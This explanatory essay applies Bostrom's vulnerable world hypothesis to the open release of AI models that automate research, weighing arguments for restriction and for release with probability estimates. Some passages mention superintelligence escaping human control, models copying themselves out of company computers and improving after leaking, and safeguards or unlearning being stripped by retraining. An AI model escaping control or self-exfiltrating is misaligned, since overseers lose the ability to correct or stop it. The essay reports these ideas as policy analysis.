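# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the open release of AI models that automate research

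## The vulnerable world hypothesis and what it says about open research models

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published it in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019. His paper deals mainly with physics, biology and war, but the hypothesis now also bears on whether AI developers should let anyone download a model that can do research, a decision they face every few months. If someone could use such a model to find a cheap technology capable of devastating civilization, then releasing the model is partly a bet that no such technology can be found.

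### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and gray ones do moderate harm or mix good with bad. Humanity has drawn many balls, mostly white, and has benefited from them. World population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. Humanity cannot put a ball back after drawing it, so the present strategy amounts to hoping that the urn contains no black ball.

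Bostrom illustrates the black ball with an imagined history he calls "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. As it turned out, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has ever had one. Bostrom imagines that physics had been different, and that Szilard had realized he could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

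Bostrom's counterfactual Szilard has to keep the discovery secret and persuade other physicists to stop publishing work that leads to it. He cannot explain why without spreading the secret, and few will listen without an explanation. Suppose he reaches President Roosevelt through Einstein, as the real Szilard did, and the government bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and some of the displaced students and staff guess the reason. Scientists abroad work it out too. The government could try to get rid of the materials instead, but no civilization can do without metal, and bits of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time. In the milder of Bostrom's two endings, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities, and the survivors live without glass or electricity under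 constant surveillance. In the harsher one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

Szilard behaves well throughout, and his government mostly does too. Their conduct makes little difference, because a fact of physics that nobody chose, or knew before drawing the ball, already determines most of what follows.

### The definition

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point gain "a set of capabilities" that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

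Bostrom calls the way the world runs now the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, because there is no dependable way to get states to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives differ widely. Many actors want money, power, status or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so caused them great harm.

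"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people and, as a share of population, more than double the combined death toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and output recovered most of the loss within a few years.

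Bostrom defines a stricter version of the hypothesis in which the threshold is human extinction. He chose a lower threshold for the main version because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, above all intense surveillance and an authority able to overrule states. The threshold should therefore depend on the remedy. Someone who thinks withholding a model is a small sacrifice compared with watching everyone on Earth could accept it to prevent a catastrophe less severe or less probable than Bostrom's, while someone who thinks the sacrifice is large will want to keep his 15 per cent threshold or raise it.

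### Four types of vulnerability

Cheap bombs are only one way for a technology to bring civilization down, and Bostrom distinguishes four.

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would want to cause mass destruction, makes devastation extremely likely. "Easy nukes" is the standard example. Very few people have the motive, but so many have the means that some will have both.

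In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can do civilization-devastating harm and have ordinary incentives to do it. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", changes a few facts about the Cold War. Missile submarines helped keep the peace because neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's fleet in a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well and the other would have been destroyed, so fear alone might have pushed either of them into war.

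In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each gain a little by doing something slightly harmful, and their combined harm is devastating. The example is "worse global warming". If the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, ordinary driving and farming might heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three.

Type-0 covers cases of bad luck, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and its first users accidentally devastate civilization after wrongly judging that the benefits were worth it. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into another form, called strange matter, and continues until it has consumed the planet. According to analysis, the chance of this is negligible, but analyses can be flawed. In 1954 the scientists behind Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test,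 calculated a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction.

The open release of research models bears most directly on Type-1 vulnerabilities, because these depend on how many people have a given ability and an open release gives it to many people at once. It also has some bearing on Type-0 vulnerabilities, because accidents become more likely as more people run experiments they only partly understand.

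### Why ease and destructiveness trade off

How easy a technology has to be to use before it creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how much a single use destroys. If anyone could build a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would plainly be vulnerable. In Bostrom's harder case, "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons. He thinks this might fall short of a civilizational vulnerability. A well-funded terrorist organization would become much more dangerous, but the great majority of cities could well escape destruction.

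In "moderately easy bio-doom," five people with modest skill still need a year, but they now produce a biological agent that kills billions from a single point of release, so only one group has to succeed. Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, which both had money and followers, sought nuclear and biological weapons.

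An example with invented numbers shows how two equally difficult attacks can lead to opposite verdicts. Let *n* be the number of groups able to carry out an attack, and *p* the chance that a given group tries and succeeds in a given year, independently of the rest. The expected number of attacks a year is then *np*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100,000 capable groups and *p* at one in 100,000, the expected number is one a year, and the chance of at least one attack is about 63 per cent in the first year and 95 per cent within three. Civilization could survive a small nuclear explosion every year, horrible as that would be, but it could not survive even one attack with the biological agent.

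If a weapon destroys one city at a time, *np* must reach the hundreds before the weapon threatens civilization, and only a weapon that is very easy to make would raise it that high. Bostrom thinks easy nukes would. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred by any punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

### What Bostrom leaves open

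Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question. He does not try to show that the urn contains a black ball, and nothing above shows that it does. His only comment on the odds is that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

His conclusion is similarly modest. The possibility of a vulnerable world gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He writes that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says very little about the drawbacks of those measures, on the grounds that they are already well known, and declines to judge whether the measures are justified overall. The paper therefore does not prove that dangerous knowledge must be restricted.

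The hypothesis concerns what happens by default and does not predict doom. Bostrom considers four possible ways to stabilize the world, one of which is restricting technology. Vulnerabilities can also close again, for example when someone invents an affordable defence.

It may be more useful to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether it is vulnerable, as Michael Nielsen does in *Which Future?* (2026), a talk he gave at the Astera Institute. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten the species. By 1960 they plausibly could, at the cost of a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen argues that in 2026 bioengineering plausibly puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost.

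### Open weights and automated research

An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights, which the developer adjusts during training and which determine what the model produces. A developer can keep the file on its own computers and let people send in requests, or it can publish the file. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, call a model open-weight when its weights are freely available for download, and they stress that other people can then use and modify it outside the developer's control. The standard definition of open-source AI also requires information about training data, which none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with. The weights are still enough to run and retrain a model.

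A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up control over it. A company that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that nobody can recall copied parameters, and assumes that a sophisticated user can remove any safeguards the developer built in. The evidence supports this assumption. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" harmful knowledge before release, but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed this by retraining on fewer than 100 examples.

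Releasing a model's weights resembles drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn in that nobody can undo either. Bostrom does not discuss the release of AI models, but he discusses a close parallel in biology. He suggests that instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine, society could have a few closely monitored firms sell synthesis as a service. A hosted model is like the service, and an open-weight model is like the machine.

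The largest models need expensive hardware, so someone who downloads the weights may still be unable to run them. Commey gives the open-weight model Kimi K3 as an example and dates effective access from when an actor has both the weights and whatever else is needed to run them. A *holder* is someone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power to run them.

Research automation means giving the steps of a research project to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on the automation of AI research, divides a project into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Automation can be slight, as when a scientist asks a model for hypotheses, or complete, as when a company deploys teams of artificial researchers for every stage. A research-automating model is one that can carry out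 most of the steps with little human help. The same stages apply to other sciences, though running the experiments may require a laboratory. OpenScientist, the open-source system that Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) present in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, does no laboratory work. A scientist sets the question, and the system searches the literature, generates hypotheses, analyses data and reports its findings.

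In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described internal systems that complete well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and often step in. Mozilla puts open-weight models about four months behind closed models in the length of task they can handle. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on a survey by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives a lag of two to five months on some benchmarks. If that lag holds, holders of open weights will have something like OpenAI's September system by early 2027, or somewhat later if OpenAI's internal systems are more capable than the ones it sells.

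### Three ways to apply the hypothesis

People who apply the vulnerable world hypothesis to AI may have in mind any of three different dangers, and open release matters differently for each.

One possibility is that the AI system is itself the black ball. Bostrom comes closest to this idea in a footnote about a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival who will take greater risks. Bostrom counts this as a Type-2a vulnerability. Nielsen describes a superintelligence that escapes human control as "a kind of recipe for ruin". This danger would begin when a company built and ran the system, even if no one else had a copy. Release would make it worse, since nobody could shut down every copy, but a rule that governed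 only downloads would not remove the original danger.

Another is that the model speeds up drawing from the urn. In an earlier talk, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) grants that the hypothesis is about the universe and technology in general, not AI specifically. But he argues that a superintelligence that accelerated science would be a "supercharger" and might quickly uncover ruinous technologies that would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never been found. His later talk puts the possible speed-up at ten or a hundred times, or more. Those figures are conjecture, and they concern superintelligence, which is a good deal more capable than a model that automates research. Nielsen's "recipe for ruin" is also narrower than Bostrom's black ball, because it means something cheap and easy that could end humanity or kill over 90 per cent of it.

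Releasing models that automate research raises this danger above all. Faster research cannot find an easily used catastrophic technology if none exists, but if one does, faster research brings its discovery forward, and open release changes who is likely to find it. In "easy nukes", the finder is Szilard, a conscientious man who tries to keep the secret. With an open-weight model, the finder could be anyone who has a copy. A member of the apocalyptic residual could search on purpose and tell nobody, or a curious amateur could find the technology by accident and post it online. Szilard feared that others were bound to have the same insight, and that fear has more force when thousands of people can put similar questions to the same model.

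For this to end in devastation, four conditions must all hold. First, an easily used catastrophic technology must exist. Second, a research-automating model must be able to find it with the resources a holder has, which must cover any physical experiments needed. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, observes that checking a candidate answer takes almost no resources in mathematics, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Third, some holder must look for the technology or stumble on it. Fourth, it must reach a person willing to use it before anyone has a defence, and the same models will also be speeding up work on defences. The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns only the first condition, and does not guarantee even that one. It could be true solely because of Type-2 vulnerabilities, in which case governments or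 industries would put the world in grave danger, while an apocalyptic loner with a research model would find nothing of use.

The remaining danger is that a model lets unskilled people use balls that humanity has already drawn, such as known pathogens. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. Open-weight models were already not far behind. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk.

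Help with known weapons and faster discovery are different dangers, but they are easy to confuse because both tend to come with examples from biology and both seem to call for the same restriction. Nielsen himself moves from one to the other within a paragraph. In terms of *n* and *p*, help with known weapons raises *n*, the number of groups able to carry out an attack that experts already understand, while faster discovery adds an attack that nobody had anticipated. Health agencies can prepare for a known pathogen, and examiners can measure whether a model coaches a novice through a known procedure because they know the right answers, but nobody can write such a test for a technology that has not been discovered.

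Discovering new threats and coaching people through known ones sometimes overlap. Bostrom defines a Type-1 vulnerability by both destructiveness and ease of use, so a model could create one without discovering anything, by making a known weapon of mass destruction simple to build. Nielsen also warns that moderately worrying findings can combine into something much worse, and a model that combined them for a novice would be both discovering and coaching. But evidence about one danger tells us little about the other. A developer who finds that a model gives no useful help with known pathogens has learned something about coaching, but very little about what the model might discover if someone with a copy left it searching for a month.

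## The case for restricting release before a dangerous discovery is made

A developer who withholds a research-automating model for fear of what people might discover with it cannot say what the discovery would be. If anyone could, the discovery would already have been made. People who favour restriction accept this awkward position because they think the time to act is before anyone knows whether there is anything to fear.

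Several writers have supplied parts of the argument, and it is easier to judge with the steps numbered:

1. A research-automating model makes research cheap.
2. Once the weights are public, many holders run searches of their own, and a few of them hope to find a weapon.
3. One of these searches finds a Type-1 technology.
4. Someone uses the technology, or publishes it and someone else uses it.
5. Nobody can recall the weights, so other holders can repeat the search.
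6. Any restriction therefore has to come before the discovery.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, the claim that some search would succeed. Research is already getting cheaper, and nobody disputes that copies of the weights would persist. A popular model would attract many users, even if fewer people could run it than download it. Step 4 follows almost directly from the definition of a Type-1 technology. But step 3 assumes both that such a technology exists and that a model could find it with the resources of someone who holds a copy. Someone who doubts either assumption can accept the other steps and still release the model, because permanent release does no harm if there is nothing the model could find. The argument does not establish how likely a single project is to succeed, which is an empirical question.

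Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion concerns only timing. A restriction might come early enough and still fail because dangerous users had a substitute, or it might work but do more harm than good.

### Why waiting for evidence may be too late

Suppose someone with a copy of an openly released model uses it to discover a Type-1 technology. A government that later learned of the discovery would achieve little by ordering the developer to withdraw the model, because copies would remain on private machines and their owners could ask them similar questions. News of the discovery would help those owners find the technology too, since people search harder for something they know exists.

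Bostrom thinks there could be very little warning of a dangerous discovery. He imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing a paper one week, and a blogger seeking page views explaining the next week how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might then have only days or hours to act. He uses the example to argue for building surveillance systems in advance, but such a short warning is also a reason to restrict research tools early.

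A model may also become more dangerous after its release. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a two-day international workshop of 20 participants, warns that AI systems can go on improving after they leak. It describes a threshold at which AI agents, helped by only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, could within about a year improve themselves or other systems enough to cause tens of millions of deaths, for example by developing new weapons. It calls for caution past that point until someone has shown that society can withstand catastrophic attacks.

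They are concerned with theft and with models that copy themselves out of a company's computers, but a public release puts the same file in more hands. If they are right, a safety test on release day gives only a lower bound on what the model will be able to do. Their threshold is less alarming than it first appears, though, because it allows up to 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, far more than a lone holder of the file would have, and they say that AI may never cross it. They also grant that the spread of AI could strengthen defences.

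### Ten people among ten million

Step 4 requires someone willing to use the technology. If Bostrom's figure of one person in a million applied to a model's ten million holders, the expected number in the apocalyptic residual would be ten, and the chance of there being none would be about one in 22,000. With 100,000 holders, the expected number would be 0.1, and the chance of there being at least one would be just under 10 per cent.

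Both inputs are guesses. Bostrom cites no survey or crime statistics for the one-in-a-million figure, and ten million is a round number for the users of a popular model that runs on affordable hardware. Ten such people would not mean ten attacks, because each would have to think of using the model to look for a weapon, persist, succeed, and then build it.

Ten is too low, though, because a holder who finds the technology by accident and posts it online makes it available to people who have never used the model. The relevant group is then the worldwide residual of about 8,000 people. A well-meaning amateur who shares a surprising result could therefore do more damage than a malicious holder who keeps it secret.

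Holders may also differ from the general population. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the ability to cause mass destruction and the wish to do so may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a good career and a lot to lose. There have been rare exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the American anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei fears that powerful AI will break this correlation by giving a "disturbed loner" the skill of a PhD virologist. For open-weight models, this suggests that the first holders, who need costly hardware and some expertise, may include fewer than one dangerous person in a million, and that the proportion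 will rise as the models become easier to run.

Amodei also gives what he considers the best objection to his own view, which is that people who could carry out a biological attack may not want to. They would risk infecting themselves, they could not easily choose their victims, and the process would take months, which requires more patience than most disturbed people have. He thinks attacks probably won't begin as soon as they become possible, but he worries about the total risk over millions of people and several years, because the motive "only has to materialize once".

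That last point holds for a pathogen that spreads by itself but not for a weapon that destroys one city at a time, so much of the case for restriction depends on how much harm a single user could do.

### One developer is enough

The same multiplication applies to developers' decisions about whether to release a model. Suppose 100 developers are able to build a dangerous model, and each has a 2 per cent chance of publishing the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. With ten developers, it would be about 18 per cent. To keep the figure for 100 developers below 10 per cent, each developer's chance of publishing would have to be no more than about 0.1 per cent.

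Real developers do not decide independently, because they read the same research, face some of the same laws and watch one another. If they always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be 2 per cent however many developers there were. The real chance is presumably between 2 and 87 per cent, and it rises as developers differ more in the laws they face, their business models and their opinions about risk.

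A harmful model can be released even if all of these developers are conscientious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgement of the common good, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group. Suppose that releasing a certain model would do somewhat more harm than good, and that 100 developers each estimate the balance. Their estimates scatter around the truth. Most are negative, but a few are mistakenly positive, and the weights become public even if only the most optimistic developer publishes them.

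The unilateralist's curse can also apply after a discovery. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb, although the Department of Energy went to court to stop it. Bostrom recounts that the writer, Howard Morland, believed secrecy let a few designated experts put subjects off limits and protected the nuclear establishment from scrutiny. One magazine could override the judgement of everyone else who knew the secrets. The scarcity of bomb material limited the danger, but a recipe using ordinary ingredients would lack that safeguard.

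As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues favour a principle of conformity, under which an agent in this position gives weight to the group's judgement instead of acting alone. A critical forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that they concede that the historical record does not support the principle. This counts against it, but the record contains no unilateral act that devastated civilization, and such an act would probably have left no historians to record it. The curse can also work in reverse. If any one of many regulators could veto a release, the most pessimistic one would decide for all of them and block too many good models.

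If the unilateralist's curse applies, voluntary restraint by most developers will not keep a dangerous model private. A restriction has to bind every developer able to build such a model, including those that think the restriction is foolish, and these developers work in several countries whose governments do not trust each other. Restricting release is therefore a much larger undertaking than one company withholding its own weights.

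### How much fewer holders would help

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of dangerous people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

A policy that reduces the residual from 8,000 people to 4,000 would prevent devastation only if causing it required more than 4,000 willing users but no more than 8,000. If a new technology allowed one person to destroy civilization, the remaining 4,000 would still be more than enough, and if devastation required 100,000 willing users, the original 8,000 would already be too few.

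Nobody knows, even roughly, how destructive the next black ball would be. Bostrom therefore suggests a prior (a probability assigned before any specific evidence comes in) that is fairly uniform on a logarithmic scale. Given a technology with which an average person can easily kill at least a million people, he considers it about equally likely that the person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is then about equally likely to fall in each tenfold band, such as 10 to 100 or 1,000 to 10,000.

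On a logarithmic scale, halving a number moves it by log₁₀ 2, or 0.30 of a tenfold band. If the possible range covers *k* bands, halving the residual lowers the risk by 0.30/*k*, or 10 percentage points for three bands, 6 for five and 5 for six, which matches Bostrom's estimate.

Purely as an illustration, the same reasoning can be applied to holders of a model instead of dangerous people. Suppose the model could discover a Type-1 technology, and that devastation follows once the model has enough holders. Suppose also that the number of holders needed is between 100 and ten million, with each of the five tenfold bands equally likely.

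| Number of holders | Chance of devastation | Reduction from ten million holders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100% | none |
| 5 million | 94% | 6 points |
| 1 million | 80% | 20 points |
| 100,000 | 60% | 40 points |
| 1,000 | 20% | 80 points |

On these assumptions, a measure that deters half the potential holders, such as a registration form or a somewhat larger file, does little. Cutting the number of holders a hundredfold removes 40 points, but it would mean replacing open release with something like a hosted service for approved customers. The same calculation can also support release. If five million people already hold a comparable model, a release that brings the total to ten million adds only 6 points.

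A uniform logarithmic prior represents ignorance, and the percentages are only as reliable as the range chosen. The table also treats all holders alike. A service that admitted 100,000 vetted scientists would probably be safer than one open to the first 100,000 people to apply, because vetting would remove some of the residual as well as reduce the number of holders.

The calculation shows why a small probability can be enough for supporters of restriction. If there is one chance in 10,000 that a Type-1 technology lies within the model's reach, then at Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths, a hundredfold cut in holders would save an expected 1.2 billion × 0.0001 × 0.4 lives, or 48,000. Anyone who expects open release to save more lives than that, for instance through faster medical research, would still have reason to release the model. The expected number of lives saved by restriction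 is proportional to the probability, which nobody has measured. At one chance in a million, it falls to 480.

### Whether Bostrom supports the conclusion

Bostrom, whose urn metaphor advocates of restriction often borrow, lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change human motives so that they no longer vary so widely, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He thinks policing and global governance together could deal with most vulnerabilities, while restricting technology and changing motives offer only limited protection.

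Withholding weights restricts technology. Bostrom calls general relinquishment of technology "exceedingly unpromising" because it would require nearly ending invention worldwide, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he adds that it can make sense to give up particular lines of work. His example is laser enrichment of uranium, which could let a country make bomb material with less energy and in a smaller plant. He does not see how slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for that. He also advises researchers to think twice before speeding up tools that make dangerous work easier, such as DNA synthesis machines, and he wonders whether glow-in-the-dark house plants are worth the risks of amateur genetic engineering.

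These examples fall under differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection arrives first. Bostrom admits that the policy makes no sense if the colour of every ball is a complete surprise. He therefore adds that the balls differ in texture, which gives some clue to their colour. For example, people can tell that laser enrichment is likely to be dangerous before anyone has perfected it.

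A research-automating model is harder to classify because it would speed up work on both vaccines and pathogens, and examining the model tells us little about what its holders will discover. The principle gives a clear reason to withhold a model trained for weapons research. For a general model, the principle may support giving defenders access some months before everyone else, a weaker measure than keeping the weights private permanently.

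Bostrom is equally doubtful about suppressing dangerous knowledge. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap" because other people can rediscover what the censor hides. He notes that when scientists tried to hold back some avian flu research, the public argument may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have. Withholding a model avoids this problem because there is no particular result to draw attention to. It is more like restricting access to materials and instruments, which he thinks works well against some threats but is useless when the ingredients are already everywhere.

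Bostrom's strongest argument for restricting release concerns delay. He considers the common excuse that if one scientist does not make a discovery, another will. He replies that a scientist whose work does not change the date of a discovery is wasting time and money and should stop anyway. A delay of even one month could matter if the dangerous technology carries a serious risk every month until defences are ready. A similar reply applies to an AI company that defends a release by saying a rival will soon publish something just as good, because a release that hardly changes what people can do cannot bring much benefit either.

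Bostrom also observes that a new black ball might be hard to use and need special equipment for its first few years. Screening the small number of people able to use it then could reduce the risk noticeably, while others prepared longer-lasting measures. This fits a policy of giving vetted researchers early access to a powerful model. But he warns that delay does not solve the problem if protection remains much harder to develop than destruction. His argument therefore gives some support to withholding a model temporarily, but very little to the idea that withholding models could make a vulnerable world safe.

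*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) uses "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as possible. Bostrom wrote it before the release of large models' weights became a major issue, so the paper applies to that only by extension. He expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short and medium term, because more people can use good software at little cost.

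His worries concern the period just before superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, the race is closer and the leader cannot pause without being overtaken. If making a system safe takes six months after the rest of it works, a developer with a year's lead can do the safety work and still finish first, while a developer with one month's lead has to skip the work or let a less careful rival overtake it. The more competitors are near the front, the more likely one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

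The 2017 paper also contains an early version of the argument about holders. Bostrom imagines that engineering a microorganism that wrecks the natural environment becomes cheap, while protecting against it remains prohibitively expensive. He expects that someone would eventually release it, whether by accident, for blackmail, in war or out of a wish for apocalypse, and he thinks this becomes more likely as more independent actors gain access to the technology.

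He does not conclude that AI should be closed. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits of advanced AI, and he considers openness about safety methods and goals plausibly good for both present and future people. He thinks the right policy on source code and science depends on complex trade-offs.

### Who argues for restriction, and in what terms

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two technology executives, Schmidt and Wang, call for an international agreement against releasing the weights of models above certain thresholds of ability, such as that of an expert virologist. They are concerned with terrorism and rival states, and base their proposal on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Once weights are public, they say, the capability is "irreversibly proliferated". They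 think that publishing a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than having it stolen by a rival superpower's spies, because terrorists are much more likely than states to use a biological weapon.

Proponents of restriction would spread a technology widely if it favours defence, and hold it back if it favours attack and the attack could be catastrophic. They put biology in the dangerous class because an engineered pathogen would multiply faster than anyone could develop a cure. They also include attacks on critical infrastructure, since power and water systems may run for years on unpatched software, whereas a frequently updated web browser is much easier to defend. The case for banning a given model therefore depends on correctly judging which side it helps more, which is hard to do for a general research model.

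The virologist threshold also covers only part of the danger in the numbered argument, since a model could fall short of it and still be good enough at research to find something new in another field. A threshold that matched step 3 would have to measure general research ability. It would restrict the models that scientists most want, so it would hinder research much more than the rule Hendrycks and colleagues propose. They would reduce the burden on researchers by letting those with a legitimate need use dangerous capabilities after an identity check. They regard restriction as temporary, a way to gain time to stockpile protective equipment and make infrastructure more resilient.

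Amodei's essay is closer to the numbered argument in describing the danger, but further from it in its remedies. He comes closest to step 3 in discussing mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Mirror organisms might be indigestible to existing ones, so they could spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. Scientists who warned about this in 2024 thought that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks that a model far more capable than any that existed in January 2026 might discover how to make them much sooner, and then help a user do so.

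Yet Amodei wants governments to intervene "as surgically as possible". He thinks they should begin with rules that make AI companies disclose what they find, and pass narrower laws as the risks become clearer, perhaps soon in the case of biological weapons. Much stronger action, he writes, would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". This is hard to reconcile with step 6, which requires action before such evidence exists. The difference may arise because he has in mind models like Claude, which Anthropic runs on computers it controls, with a filter that blocks answers about biological weapons. If new evidence appears, Anthropic can tighten the filter for every user at once, which a developer that has published its model's weights cannot do.

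*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, criticises Amodei's essay for never mentioning open models in nearly 20,000 words. The post argues that most of the defences the essay proposes would fail for open models, because users can switch off any filter when they run a model on their own hardware, and nobody can exclude bad actors when models can be downloaded anonymously. It discusses Bostrom's black balls and gives mirror life as an example of a technology that such a model might help someone develop. But the post opposes regulating open-source AI today. It describes open-source software as one of humanity's most valuable public goods and asks people to look for alternatives to regulation while there is still time.

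The post also records an answer from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. He thought a minor laboratory might release an open-weight model in 2028 that matched the best model of early 2027. By then, he expected, governments and companies would have large numbers of superintelligent systems that could discover a terrorist group using the open model, or limit the damage if the group succeeded. On this view there is little need to restrict release, because defenders will always have something much stronger. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* replies that AI help with biological weapons is arriving before those defensive systems, and that open models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. More recent estimates put the gap at 2 to 5 months. Whether that lead is enough for defenders depends on how fast closed models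 are improving at the time and whether defenders have some idea what to look for.

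## The case for releasing the models openly

Some people who favour open release see little reason to think that the urn contains a black ball. If it doesn't, restricting the models would give up useful research and prevent nothing. Others accept that it may contain one but still favour release, because they think a civilization would cope better if many people could do advanced research than if only a few could.

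### The Friendly World Hypothesis

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization "near-inevitable", even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. He offers this as a very rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis, with a continuum of positions in between.

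The two hypotheses can both be true because they use different thresholds. Nielsen is concerned with the end of civilization, whereas Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation. If a new technology let angry individuals destroy hundreds of cities without ending civilization, the world could be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and friendly by Nielsen's. A defender of open release therefore needs the stronger claim that no easily used technology will cause devastation on Bostrom's scale.

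For most of his life Nielsen took a friendly world for granted. He held that science does good on balance, that people should pursue it aggressively, and that restrictions should fall only on obviously harmful applications. Governments ban leaded petrol and asbestos, for instance, but not the basic research behind them. By the same principle, they would punish harmful uses of a research model but not restrict the model itself. Nielsen also suspects that people will never discover most of the technologies that physics allows, because there are exponentially many ways to arrange matter. Some black balls may therefore do no harm because nobody will ever discover them.

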